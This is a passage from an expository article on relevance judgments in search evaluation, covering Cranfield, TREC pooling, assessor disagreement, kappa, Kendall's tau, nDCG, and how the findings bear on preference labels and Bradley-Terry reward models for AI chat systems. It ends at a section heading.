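# Relevance judgments in search research and what they teach about preference labels for AI

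## How search systems are scored with human relevance judgments

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science that studies search engines. Its researchers compare systems using relevance judgments, which are decisions about whether a document answers an information need. The people who make these decisions are called assessors or judges, and in recent years language models have taken on the role too. The practice dates back to the 1950s and 1960s, as does the main worry about it, which is that two assessors often disagree about the same document. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports that experiments since 1968 have found that the ranking of the compared systems stays stable despite such disagreement. Developers of AI chat systems now rely on a similar label, a rater's preference between two answers, and raters often disagree about those too. It is uncertain whether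 the finding from search applies to preference labels, because developers use them to train models as well as to compare them.

### From live users to fixed judgments

Disagreement about relevance spoiled one of the earliest tests in the field. In 1953 two teams compared rival ways of indexing a library on a set of 98 questions. They agreed that 1,390 documents were relevant and disagreed about another 1,577, according to Swanson (1988), cited in the textbook notes *References and further reading*. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) reports that one team took a more liberal view of relevance than the other. After two days of meetings, the teams were still arguing about what the first question meant.

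*The Significance of the Cranfield Tests on Index Languages* (Cleverdon, 1991) describes the first large test designed by Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield, in England. To avoid arguments, he based each of 1,200 search questions on one particular paper and counted a search as successful if it found that paper. The collection held 18,000 aeronautics papers, indexed under four competing systems, and all four succeeded in roughly 74 to 82% of cases. Critics objected that questions written from the documents were artificial. Cleverdon also wanted to study indexing methods in isolation, "freed as far as possible from the contamination of operational variables", which this test did not let him do.

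For his second experiment, Cranfield 2, Cleverdon wrote to some 200 researchers who had recently published papers. He asked them to state as a question the problem their paper addressed, to add any further questions that had come up in the work, and to rate the references they had cited for relevance to each question on a scale from 1 to 5. The references became the collection of 1,400 documents. Six students then spent three months screening the documents against the questions, and sent the possibly relevant ones to the researcher who had written the question for a final decision. (Cleverdon counts 279 questions at this stage; Sanderson gives 221 for the finished collection.) Cleverdon thought it vital to judge every document against every question, so the collection had to be small.

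Once the relevance judgments existed, experimenters could test a search system without users. They could run the questions through the system, look up each returned document in the list of judgments and compute a score. Anyone with a new system could do the same years later. Researchers call the documents, questions and judgments together a test collection. Cleverdon used his to rank 29 indexing languages by performance. The plain words of the documents, with variant endings merged, came first, and the elaborate languages built on concepts mostly came last. Cleverdon said the result was so unexpected that people found it hard to believe.

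Cleverdon and his colleague Keen had listed five things that matter in a search: whether the system presents the relevant documents, whether it withholds the others, how long it takes, how it displays the results, and how much effort the user must make. A test collection covers only the first two. It also rests on assumptions that nobody believes literally. Voorhees lists them in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST: being relevant means being on the right subject; the relevance of one document does not depend on the others, so a second copy of a news story is worth as much as the first; all relevant documents are equally desirable; the user's need does not change during the search; and one set of judgments can represent all users.

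Her defence is that the scores are only for comparing systems on the same documents, questions and judgments. A score of 0.4 means nothing by itself and should not be compared with a score from another collection. Disagreement between assessors therefore matters only if it changes the comparison between systems. Nearly every later defence of relevance judgments by search researchers depends on this argument.

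The choice of score can change which system ranks best, even when the relevance judgments stay the same. Cleverdon gives an example from a 1968 evaluation of MEDLARS, a medical search service with five centres. He calculated what each centre spent per relevant citation, adding a fine of 20 cents for every irrelevant one. Centre A was cheapest at $1.42 and Centre E most expensive at $2.13. He then assumed that users wanted only thirty relevant papers, and applied the fine to any beyond that number as well. This made Centre E cheapest at $4.13 and Centre A most expensive at $5.30. He attached no importance to the figures themselves and offered them as a warning about interpretation.

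### TREC and pooling

By the mid-1970s, commercial services were searching hundreds of thousands of documents, too many for any group of students to read against every question. Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed running several independent searches for each question, merging the results, and having assessors judge only those documents. They called this pooling. The idea was little used until November 1992, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which still runs and held its thirty-fourth edition in 2025 (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)*).

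In its first eight years, TREC centred on a task called ad hoc search, and Sanderson describes the procedure. Each year NIST's assessors wrote 50 topics. A topic is a statement of an information need, with a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative that defines what counts as relevant. Topic 200, for example, is about the impact of foreign textile imports on the US textile industry. Under its narrative, the impact may be positive or negative, and research in the textile field counts as part of the industry. NIST sent the topics and documents to research groups around the world. Each group used its own system to produce a run, which is a set of ranked lists with up to 1,000 documents per topic. NIST merged the top 100 documents from each run (in later years often the top 50) and sorted them by document number, so that the assessor could not tell how highly any system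 had ranked them.

One assessor then judged the pool for a topic, and the organisers tried to make sure that this was the person who had written it. Treating that person's judgment as final settled the argument that had wrecked the 1953 test, since any other reader, however careful, would be interpreting someone else's need. Most assessors are contractors with a strong background in analysis, according to NIST's *TREC Lingo*. The working definition in NIST's *Data* (2000) asks them to imagine writing a report on the topic and to count a document as relevant if they would use information from it. They answer yes or no, and a single useful passage is enough for a yes. This is a low bar. When Sormunen re-examined 38 topics with a finer scale, about half of the relevant documents were only marginally relevant.

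Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, although some of them are relevant. The harm depends on which relevant documents are left out. If a new system finds relevant documents by a method that none of the pooled systems used, nobody has judged those documents, and the system gets no credit for them on topic after topic. This error is systematic because it depends on a property of the system, whereas a random error, such as an assessor's slip of attention, is equally likely to affect any system. Voorhees, in *Building Reusable Test Collections*, describes a check for systematic error. The experimenter deletes every relevant document that only one team found, rescores all the runs and looks at how far that team drops. TREC's older collections did well on this check. In much larger collections, documents that merely repeat the topic's words can fill the top 100 places, and the pool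 then favours systems that match words. In earlier slides, she concludes that bias is much worse than incompleteness, and that a smaller, fair set of judgments is always preferable to a larger one that may be biased.

### One ranked list, two assessors

An invented example shows how the usual measures work. A system returns ten documents for one topic. Ruth, who wrote the topic, judges five of them relevant. Paul, who has only her written topic to go by, judges four of the same ten relevant. The collection holds no other relevant documents. The last two columns give precision at each rank where the assessor found a relevant document. Precision is the share of documents up to that rank that the assessor judged relevant.

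| Rank | Ruth | Paul | Precision (Ruth) | Precision (Paul) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 2/2 | |
| 3 | no | no | | |
| 4 | yes | yes | 3/4 | 2/4 |
| 5 | no | yes | | 3/5 |
| 6 | no | no | | |
| 7 | yes | yes | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| 8 | no | no | | |
| 9 | yes | no | 5/9 | |
| 10 | no | no | | |

Overlap is the number of documents that both assessors call relevant, divided by the number that at least one of them calls relevant. Ruth and Paul share three (ranks 1, 4 and 7) out of six, so their overlap is 0.5. The two teams of 1953 shared 1,390 out of 2,967, an overlap of 0.47. The measure ignores documents that both assessors reject, because in most searches these are the great majority, and counting them would make any two people appear to agree.

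Cohen's kappa deals with the same difficulty by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. In the form that AL Hariri (2023) teaches it,

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Ruth and Paul give the same answer on seven documents out of ten, so observed agreement is 0.7. Ruth says yes to 50% of the documents and Paul to 40%. If they answered at random at those rates, both would say yes with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and both would say no with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Chance agreement is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters most when relevant documents are rare. Two assessors who each said yes at random to one document in a hundred would agree on 98% of the documents, with an expected kappa of zero.

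Overlap and kappa describe the assessors. Average precision describes the system, as seen through one assessor's judgments. It takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, adds these values up and divides by R, the number of relevant documents in the collection:

AP = (1/R) × Σ precision(k) × rel(k),

where k runs down the ranks and rel(k) is 1 if the document at rank k is relevant and 0 if not. A relevant document that the system never returned adds nothing to the sum but still counts in R. On Ruth's judgments the system scores (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.57 + 0.56)/5 = 0.78. On Paul's it scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.57)/4 = 0.67. The system did exactly the same thing both times.

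How much a disagreement changes the score depends on the document's rank. If Ruth changed her mind about the document at rank 9, average precision would rise from 0.78 to 0.83, but if she changed her mind about the one at rank 1 instead, it would drop to 0.47. A single kappa doesn't reflect this difference, since either change is one judgment out of ten.

### Four systems, two orders

Researchers average each system's scores over all topics to get its mean average precision, then rank the systems by it. Suppose Ruth and Paul each judge fifty topics, and four systems, W, X, Y and Z, score as follows.

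| System | Mean average precision (Ruth) | Mean average precision (Paul) |
|---|---|---|
| W | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| X | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Y | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Z | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Every score is lower under Paul. The order is W, X, Y, Z for Ruth and W, Y, X, Z for him. Kendall's tau measures how similar two such orders are. Take every pair of systems, count the pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) and those that they put in opposite orders (D), and divide the difference by the number of pairs:

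tau = (C − D) / (N(N − 1)/2).

Four systems make six pairs. Only X and Y change places, so five pairs keep their order and one is reversed, which makes tau (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical orders give a tau of 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give values near 0. That one swap lowers tau by 0.33 because there are so few systems. With forty systems there are 780 pairs, and one swap would lower tau by less than 0.003.

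Search researchers commonly treat two rankings as equivalent when tau reaches 0.9, as Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008) note in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*. At 0.9, 95% of pairs are in the same order, which still allows 39 reversals among forty systems. Tau also gives every reversal the same weight, wherever it occurs, though people who run comparisons mostly want to know which systems are best. Using data from TREC's eighth year, Yilmaz and colleagues ranked the systems once with the full judgments and once with a pool of only the top document from each run. Tau between the two rankings was 0.733, which looks like fair agreement, but it was 0.955 among the ten worst systems and −0.378 among the ten best. The small pool had therefore put the best systems closer to reverse order than to the correct one. Yilmaz and colleagues propose a variant of tau that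 compares each system only with those ranked above it, so that mistakes near the top count for more.

The example of Ruth and Paul contains two kinds of agreement. Overlap and kappa measure item-level agreement, which is agreement about single documents. Tau measures system-level agreement, which is agreement about the order of systems after averaging. Either can be high while the other is low. Two assessors might differ on a third of all documents and still rank every system identically. Or they might differ on very few documents, all of which one system is good at finding, and disagree about whether that system is the best.

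### Graded judgments and nDCG

Average precision accepts only yes or no. Many later collections grade relevance on a scale, and for these the usual score is nDCG, normalised discounted cumulated gain, from Järvelin and Kekäläinen, in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*. They start from two observations: a highly relevant document is worth more than a marginal one, and any document is worth less the further down the list it stands, because the user is less likely to get that far. So each document contributes its grade, divided by a discount that grows slowly with rank. The sum over the first n ranks is the discounted cumulated gain:

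DCG(n) = rel(1) + Σ rel(i) / log₂(i), for i from 2 to n.

Here rel(i) is the grade of the document at rank i. The logarithm makes for a gentle discount, under which a document at rank 1,024 still earns a tenth of its grade. To put topics on a common scale, one then divides by the gain of the best possible ordering, in which the highest grades all come first:

nDCG(n) = DCG(n) / ideal DCG(n).

Suppose Ruth grades the documents at ranks 1 and 4 as highly relevant (2) and those at ranks 2, 7 and 9 as marginal (1). The gain over ten ranks is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 4.67. The ideal order (2, 2, 1, 1, 1) would give 5.56, so nDCG is 0.84. If the system swapped the documents at ranks 2 and 4, nDCG would rise to 0.93, but average precision would not change because it treats both documents as equally relevant.

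Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) has several versions. A common one, from Burges and colleagues, replaces each grade with 2 to the power of the grade, minus 1, so a grade of 3 counts seven times as much as a grade of 1. It then divides that value by the logarithm of one more than the document's rank. Sanderson illustrates a limitation of nDCG. Because the score is relative to the best available documents, a system gets a perfect 1 on a topic with only marginally relevant documents if it lists them first.

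### Preference labels and the reward model

A relevance judgment is absolute, meaning that the assessor rates a document on its own, either as relevant or not or with a grade such as 2. An assessor can also make a relative judgment by saying which of two documents is better. Search researchers noticed early that this might be easier. Rees and Schultz reported in the 1960s that their groups of judges agreed almost perfectly on the relative ordering of documents, but few others followed this up for decades.

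Developers of AI chat systems rely heavily on relative judgments. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, and the recorded choice is a preference label. The developers then train a reward model on many such labels. This is usually a language model altered to output one number, a score r for an answer to a given prompt. Raters don't supply these scores, so they have to be inferred from the choices, which requires an assumption about how scores and choices are connected.

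The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any sort. It puts the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give A a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to 0.73, two points to 0.88, and three points to 0.95. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score for a prompt would not change any prediction.

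Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that raters actually made become as probable as possible. For each label the loss is

loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))),

and training lowers its average over all the labels. Take a pair on which the model currently gives A a lead of one point. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and the label pushes the two scores slightly further apart, with a force of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31 and the push goes the other way with a force of 0.73. A label that contradicts the model therefore moves it almost three times as far as one that confirms it, and the formula makes no distinction between a label that corrects the model and one that is a rater's mistake.

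The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement between raters. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A to B, the loss is smallest when A scores 0.85 points higher than B, the gap that predicts a 70% preference for A. But many datasets hold only one label per pair, so the reward model is trained on a plain win for A or for B. It can then learn that opinion on the pair is divided only by generalising from similar pairs.

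Once trained, the reward model takes the place of the raters. It scores answers from a second model, the one that people will talk to, and that model's training makes high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has seen most of the answers that the reward model scores.

Preference labels can be used the way TREC uses relevance judgments, by collecting answers from several chat systems and ranking the systems by how often their answers win. The labels then end up in a handful of averages, and the findings of search research apply directly. A reward model, however, has to use the same labels to score every answer that the model it helps train might produce, and there is no final ranking in which errors in single scores could cancel out. Training does some averaging, since many labels on similar pairs affect the same scores. Averaging over fifty topics seems to protect the order of search systems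 from raters' disagreements, but a high tau between such orders does not show whether the averaging in training protects single scores too.

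## Judging the same documents twice, from 1968 to TREC

The evidence that averaging preserves the ranking of search systems comes from a handful of experiments. In each, the experimenter has a second person judge the same documents, scores the same systems on both sets of judgments, and compares the two rankings. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, found only seven such experiments in forty years, during which the field ran hundreds of ordinary tests.

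### Early doubts about the judges

Researchers knew that relevance judgments were inconsistent before anyone measured how this affected rankings. In 1964 Resnick and Savage asked 46 technical professionals which of 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then asked them again a month later. According to Saracevic, those who read the full documents agreed with their own earlier judgments 54% of the time, compared with 70% for those who saw only a citation. These results raise doubts about TREC's later practice of treating the topic author's judgment as final, since the same person might have judged differently a month later.

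Cuadra and Katter (1967) studied disagreement between people by having 230 psychology students rate nine journal abstracts against eight short statements of an information need. The ratings of different judges correlated at only 0.41 to 0.49, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly, and the more experienced students did little better. Cuadra and Katter sorted the influences on a judgment into five groups: the document, the wording of the request, the conditions of judging, the rating scale, and the judge. If the instructions and the scale affect the answers, then the experimenter who chooses them partly decides what counts as relevant, which is a deeper problem than low agreement.

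### Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, Burgin

*Relevance assessment and retrieval system evaluation* (Lesk and Salton, 1968) reported the first direct test. Salton's group had built SMART, an experimental system that indexed and ranked documents by computer. The collection held 1,268 abstracts in library and information science. Eight students or librarians wrote a total of 48 queries, and each judged all the abstracts for their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts for six queries that someone else had written. The two sets of judgments agreed at a rate of only 30%. Lesk and Salton combined them to make two more sets, one of documents that both judges called relevant and one of documents that either did. They then scored three search methods on all four sets, and the methods ranked in the same order each time.

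Three methods can be ranked in only six ways, so an identical ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two combined sets were also not independent of the first two. Lesk and Salton's stronger finding was that average precision and average recall (the share of relevant documents a system finds) did not change significantly. In later experiments with larger collections, the scores changed more.

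The two also looked for the reason. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) recounts that early studies by Salton and Cleverdon showed assessors tend to agree about the documents that systems rank highest and disagree further down the list. Since the usual scores depend most on the top of the list, disagreement near the bottom should have little effect on them. The explanation was plausible, but nobody tested it closely until researchers had many more documents that had been judged twice.

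Cleverdon's second Cranfield experiment had ranked indexing languages made of plain single words above more elaborate ones, and critics such as Swanson suspected that this result came from the way he had obtained the relevance judgments. Cleverdon tested this in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (1970). Three experts in aerodynamics separately judged documents for 42 of the Cranfield questions, and he recalculated the results for nineteen of the indexing languages with each expert's judgments. The three new rankings correlated with the original at 0.92, 0.92 and 0.94, and the single-word languages still ranked highest.

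Nineteen languages make 171 pairs, so this was a much harder test than a comparison of three methods. But different kinds of rank correlation give different values for the same two orders. In the four-system example of Ruth and Paul, swapping X and Y gave a Kendall's tau of 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which is based on how many places each system has moved, would be 0.8. It is therefore risky to compare Cleverdon's figures directly with the taus that TREC researchers report.

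Burgin's 1992 experiment shows most clearly how averaging over queries can hide the effect of disagreement between judges. He used 1,239 documents about cystic fibrosis and 100 queries, with four existing sets of relevance judgments. One set came from the person who wrote the query, one from nine other researchers, one from four postdoctoral fellows, and one from a medical bibliographer. Agreement between the sets was 40%. Burgin compared six ways of representing the documents, such as by their titles or by index terms. Performance averaged over all the queries did not differ noticeably between the sets of judgments, but performance on individual queries often did. The judges and documents were the same in both analyses, so the stability came from the averaging.

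Saracevic's review also includes two less clear-cut results. In 1979 Kazhdan compared the judgments of a single expert with those of a group of thirty, on 2,600 documents in electrical engineering and 60 queries. Seven document representations ranked in the same order under both sets of judgments, with one exception. In 1996 Wallis and Thom took seven queries from a collection of computer science papers and had two judges assess 80 highly ranked documents for each query. Agreement with the original judgments was 48%, well above the 30% found by Lesk and Salton, yet the order of the two search techniques depended on which set of judgments was used. The techniques scored close together on every set, and with so few queries, a few changed judgments could reverse the result. The rate of agreement between judges is therefore a poor guide to whether a ranking will hold, unless we also know how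 many queries were averaged and how far apart the systems scored.

### Harter's objection

In *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, Harter (1996) argued that the field could no longer assume that variation between judges made no significant difference. He called for "thorough, rigorous, and extensive tests" of when it did and did not. He wrote that experimenters had mostly answered such criticism with silence. He knew of the experiments by Lesk and Salton, Cleverdon, Kazhdan and Burgin, but largely dismissed them because they did not deal with the variables that affect real users.

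Saracevic replied that the experiments were few but could not be dismissed, since their results mostly agreed. Voorhees gave critics of test collections a similar answer. She accepted that judgments vary between people, and within one person over time, but saw no evidence that this variation affects comparisons between systems.

These replies address only half of Harter's complaint. More double judging can show whether systems keep the same ranking when the judge changes, but not whether they would keep it if the need changed, because the second assessor works from the same written query as the first, usually under the same instructions. Of Cuadra and Katter's five groups of influences, the experiments mainly varied one, the judge, and kept the wording of the request and the conditions of judging the same or nearly so. Harter's point about real users, whose needs shift as they read, remains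 unanswered. His demand for larger and more rigorous tests was easier to meet, and NIST was well placed to meet it.

### Voorhees and the TREC-4 topics

TREC's fourth year, in 1995, had 49 topics, and the person who wrote each topic judged its pool of documents. Voorhees then had two more NIST assessors judge each topic again. She presented a first version of the study in 1998 and published it in 2000 as *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*. Fourteen people took part, some on more topics than others, according to NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide from one of her talks.

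The pools were too large to judge in full three times, so the secondary assessors received at most 200 documents per topic that the topic's author had called relevant and at most 200 that the author had rejected. When there were more than 200 of either kind, the 200 were chosen at random. The secondary assessors re-judged an average of 105 relevant documents per topic. Every topic had more than 200 rejected documents, so they always saw only a sample of those. Voorhees dropped one topic for which a secondary assessor found nothing relevant, which left 48.

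The topic's author had an overlap of 0.42 with one secondary assessor and 0.49 with the other. All three had similar backgrounds, worked for the same employer and read the same topic statement, yet the author and each secondary assessor agreed on fewer than half of the documents that either of them called relevant.

Voorhees created new sets of judgments by picking one of the three assessors at random for each topic and using that person's judgments. She did this rather than compare three rankings, one for each set of assessors, because it was largely a matter of chance who ended up as the first or second assessor on a topic. TREC's official judgments also combine different people's decisions on different topics. With 48 topics, there are 3^48 possible sets, or about 8 × 10^22, and she drew 100,000 of them. Each one is a test collection that NIST might have produced if different people had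 happened to do the judging.

Voorhees then ranked the 33 systems by mean average precision on the sampled sets. The mean tau between the resulting rankings was 0.938, which means that two rankings differed on average on about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems, or 3%. In her slides, she reports similar results with other effectiveness measures, topic sets and groups of assessors. The results also held when she combined the assessors' judgments, whether she counted a document as relevant if any assessor had called it relevant or only if all of them had.

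The custom of treating two rankings as equivalent at a tau of about 0.9 grew out of this work. Sanderson and colleagues describe that level as the disagreement researchers expect from variation in relevance judgments alone. If a cheaper judging method produces a ranking that differs from the official one by no more than this, researchers can say that the method alters the ranking no more than changing the assessor would.

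### How likely two systems are to swap

A mean tau covers all pairs of systems at once, but a researcher usually wants to compare an existing system with a proposed improvement. Voorhees therefore also estimated the probability of a swap, in which a change of assessors reverses the usual order of two systems. For each pair, she counted how many of the sampled judgment sets put each system ahead, then divided the smaller count by the total number of sets. A value of 0 means that the same system always wins, and 0.5 means that the winner depends entirely on who judged. Swaps did occur, but Saracevic describes their probability as relatively small.

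Two systems are more likely to change places when their scores are close. As an invented example, suppose the gap in mean average precision between two systems varies from one judgment set to another, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the average gap is 0.03, the order reverses in about one set in 700. If it is 0.005, the order reverses in 31% of them. A typical TREC evaluation includes many widely separated pairs, such as the best system and the worst, and these raise tau even though they are easy to order. The 3% of pairs that changed places in Voorhees's experiment could therefore include a good share of the close comparisons, which matter to someone deciding whether a small change to a system has helped. This also supports the warning by Yilmaz and colleagues that a high tau can hide disorder among the best systems.

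### The overlap over the whole pool

Webber, Chandar and Carterette (2012), in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, re-examined the TREC-4 judgments and found that the overlap figures were too high because of how the documents were sampled. On an average topic, the secondary assessors received 91% of the documents that the topic's author had judged relevant but only 14% of those the author had rejected. They could therefore disagree with almost any of the author's acceptances but few of the rejections, so most possible disagreement about rejected documents went unrecorded.

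Webber and colleagues corrected for this by assuming that assessors would have judged the unsampled documents like the sampled ones and scaling the counts up to the full pool. The resulting estimates for the topic's author and the first secondary assessor, per thousand documents, are below.

| | Secondary: relevant | Secondary: not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| **Author: relevant** | 42 | 40 |
| **Author: not relevant** | 48 | 870 |

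The two assessors agree on 912 documents out of a thousand, but nearly all of these are documents that both reject. Cohen's kappa for the table is about 0.44. The secondary assessor turned down almost half of what the author accepted and accepted slightly more documents from the author's rejects. Averaged topic by topic, the overlap falls from 0.42 to 0.30 for the first secondary assessor and from 0.49 to 0.35 for the second. (The figure of 30% that Saracevic quotes for the same experiment measures something else, the overlap among all three assessors on the sampled documents.)

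The correction makes the main finding more striking, since the order of systems held even though assessors shared only about a third of their relevant documents. But it also casts some doubt on the tau of 0.938. Rejected documents that no secondary assessor read could not add disagreement to the 100,000 judgment sets, so the orders might have differed somewhat more if the secondary assessors had judged the full pools.

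### Why the scores moved and the order held

In the TREC-4 experiment, the absolute scores did depend on the assessor. Voorhees lists this among the limits of test collections, since changing the assessor changes every system's score.

The table above helps to explain how the scores can change while the order of the systems stays the same. When the secondary assessor replaces the author, every system loses credit for the same 40 documents and must now find the same 48 others. Most systems had returned many of the same documents, so their scores rise and fall together. A system falls behind its rivals only if it had found unusually many of the 40 lost documents or finds unusually few of the 48 new ones. Over 48 topics with various assessors, these differences tend to even out.

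Webber and colleagues ran simulations that separate the amount of judging error from how evenly it is spread. They wanted to predict how systems would score under a second assessor without paying for a full second judging. Their simpler method randomly flipped the topic author's judgments at the rates at which the real second assessor had disagreed. The more refined method made the chance of a flip depend on how highly the systems had ranked the document. They tried each method with one setting for all topics and with a separate setting for each topic, then compared the results with those from the real second assessor.

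| Simulated second assessor | Typical error in mean average precision | Tau with the order under the real one |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips, one rate for all topics | 0.102 | 0.911 |
| Random flips, a rate for each topic | 0.114 | 0.919 |
| Flips that depend on rank, one model for all topics | 0.035 | 0.851 |
| Flips that depend on rank, a model for each topic | 0.015 | 0.867 |

Flipping judgments at random cut mean average precision to half its true value or less, because it scattered the newly relevant documents across the pool, mostly where no system had ranked them highly. The drop was similar for every system, so the systems stayed in the same order. The refined method predicted the scores almost exactly but the order less well.

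The refined method went wrong because its errors favoured certain systems. It was more likely to count a document as relevant if many systems had ranked it highly. This helped systems that behaved like the majority, because they returned many such documents. An unusual system, such as one in which a person had written the queries by hand, benefited less. So a small error that depended on the system did more harm to the ranking than a large one that affected all systems alike. Anyone who relies on a comparison of systems therefore learns more from whether the disagreement between judges favours some systems than from how much the judges disagree on average.

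The simulations also show that agreement between rankings depends only partly on the judges. Webber and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment in which Soboroff and others labeled documents relevant at random. The resulting ranking of systems still correlated moderately with the ranking from human judgments. Random labels reflect no judgment of relevance, so this correlation must come from the systems and the pool, for example because documents that many systems return are more likely to enter the pool and receive a label. A tau of 0.938 should therefore be compared with the tau from random labels as well as with zero.

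### Whether judges agree at the top of the list

Webber and colleagues also had the data to examine the old explanation that assessors agree about the documents that systems rank highest. They gave each document a score for how highly the systems as a group had ranked it. A run that puts the document first contributes 7.5, one that puts it at rank 100 contributes 3.3, one that puts it at rank 1,000 contributes 1, and one that does not return it contributes nothing. The document's score s is the average over all runs. For each topic they then fitted a curve for the probability that the second assessor calls a document relevant:

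P(relevant) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s))).

They fitted one curve to the documents that the first assessor had accepted and another to those the assessor had rejected. A positive b means that the second assessor was more likely to accept documents that the systems ranked highly. Across the TREC-4 topics and a second set from TREC-6, b was positive in 247 of 296 cases (significantly so in 154) and significantly negative in two.

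Topic 215 from TREC-4 illustrates the size of the effect. For documents that the author had accepted, a was −2.1 and b was 0.9. If every run had ranked such a document at about 50, its score would be 4, and the second assessor would accept it with a probability of 82%. If every run had ranked it at about 1,000, the probability would be 23%. For documents that the author had rejected, a was −4.1 and b was 0.8, and the second assessor's probabilities of accepting them at those ranks would be 29% and 4%.

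The explanation that goes back to Lesk and Salton is therefore right about accepted documents. Across all the TREC-4 topics, when the first assessor judged a document relevant, the second almost always agreed if the systems had ranked it near the top, but only about half the time if they had ranked it far down. The pattern reverses for rejected documents. The second assessor will probably disagree with the rejection of a document that most systems ranked very highly, and will nearly always agree with the rejection of one ranked far down. Highly ranked rejects are rare, which is why the explanation mostly works. But each of them is near the top of many lists, where changing a single judgment has the largest effect on average precision.

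Rank does not account for all of the disagreement between assessors, since the curves differed widely from topic to topic. It also does not show why they disagree. Assessors may read carelessly, understand the topic differently, or differ in how closely a document must match the topic to count as relevant, and any of these could produce the same pattern.

### Drift within a single assessor

Sanderson and colleagues found a pattern in the inconsistencies of individual assessors. They looked for pairs of documents with almost the same text that the same assessor had judged. TREC's judgment files preserve the order in which assessors saw the documents, so the distance between two documents in a file indicates roughly how much time passed between the judgments. If the inconsistencies were only occasional slips, the pairs judged inconsistently would be no further apart in the file than those judged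 consistently.

In all three sets of collections that Sanderson and colleagues examined, the inconsistent pairs lay further apart than the consistent ones. In a large collection of US government web pages, the average distance was 248 documents for inconsistent pairs and 165 for consistent ones. In an older web collection it was 455 and 207, and in the news collections of TREC-7 and TREC-8 it was 89 and 63. They conclude that assessors' idea of what is relevant shifts as they work. In the older web collection, they saw hardly any shift between not relevant and highly relevant, and the changes mostly involved documents near a boundary between grades.

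This error is systematic because it depends on when the assessor reached the document. It need not favour any system, since NIST sorts the pool by document number, but Sanderson and colleagues found what appeared to be a noticeable effect on the ranking of runs. Hiding the systems from the assessor prevents deliberate favouritism, but a system can still gain or lose if the documents it tends to return happen to come up early or late.

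### Waterloo's judgments and a different task

The TREC-4 assessors had the same employer and used the same working methods. Voorhees found a more independent comparison in TREC-6, where a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada had made its own judgments while preparing an entry. The team wrote queries, judged the top results, and revised the queries. It judged more than 13,000 documents for the 50 topics this way, before NIST's assessors had made their judgments. The Waterloo judges used three grades, and Voorhees counted the middle one, marginally relevant, as not relevant.

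The overlap between Waterloo's and NIST's judgments was 0.33. Voorhees ranked 74 systems on both sets and again found the order stable. Sanderson and colleagues put the tau at around 0.9 for her experiments as a whole. The test is tougher than TREC-4 because the judges had a different background and way of working. It is also less clean, because the documents came from Waterloo's own searches rather than a random sample, so nobody can scale the overlap up to the full pool. Webber and colleagues later rescored runs on these judgments, including Waterloo's own, and a run has an obvious advantage when the people who built it also decide what is relevant.

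TREC-8 extended the method to question answering, in which systems return short pieces of text instead of whole documents. Three assessors judged the answers to each of 198 questions. NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)* describes the same procedure as for TREC-4. Researchers sampled 100,003 of the 3 to the power 198 possible sets that use one assessor per question. They also had an adjudicated set, in which someone had resolved the assessors' disagreements. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* gives a mean tau of 0.963 between single-assessor sets and 0.956 between those sets and the adjudicated set. On average, 15 pairs of systems changed places in the first comparison and 18 in the second. Using one assessor per question therefore ranked the systems almost the same way as using three and an adjudicator. This does not show that the single assessors' answers were correct, and a developer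 who wanted to use the answers one at a time would still have had reason to have them adjudicated.

In a 2001 study by Voorhees, the definition of relevance changed along with the judgments, and so did the ranking of systems. Assessors had judged the web pages of TREC-9 on three grades, and Saracevic reports that the systems best at finding highly relevant pages were not the ones best at finding relevant pages in general. In the TREC-4 experiment, by contrast, all the assessors had applied the same definition, though they interpreted it differently. Two systems may really differ in how well they find highly relevant pages, and averaging over topics will not remove that difference.

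Researchers have since repeated the experiment under less favourable conditions. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* applies it to modern neural systems, which developers may have tuned for years to one set of assessors' opinions. In *Relevance assessment*, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008) replaced the expert assessors with people who knew neither the subject nor the task, and advised caution in using their judgments to compare systems.

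## Judges who differ in expertise, strictness or care

In Voorhees's TREC-4 experiment, the ranking of systems hardly changed from one judge to another, but her judges were very similar. Later experiments used judges who had less in common, and the rankings changed more.

### Topic authors, colleagues and outsiders

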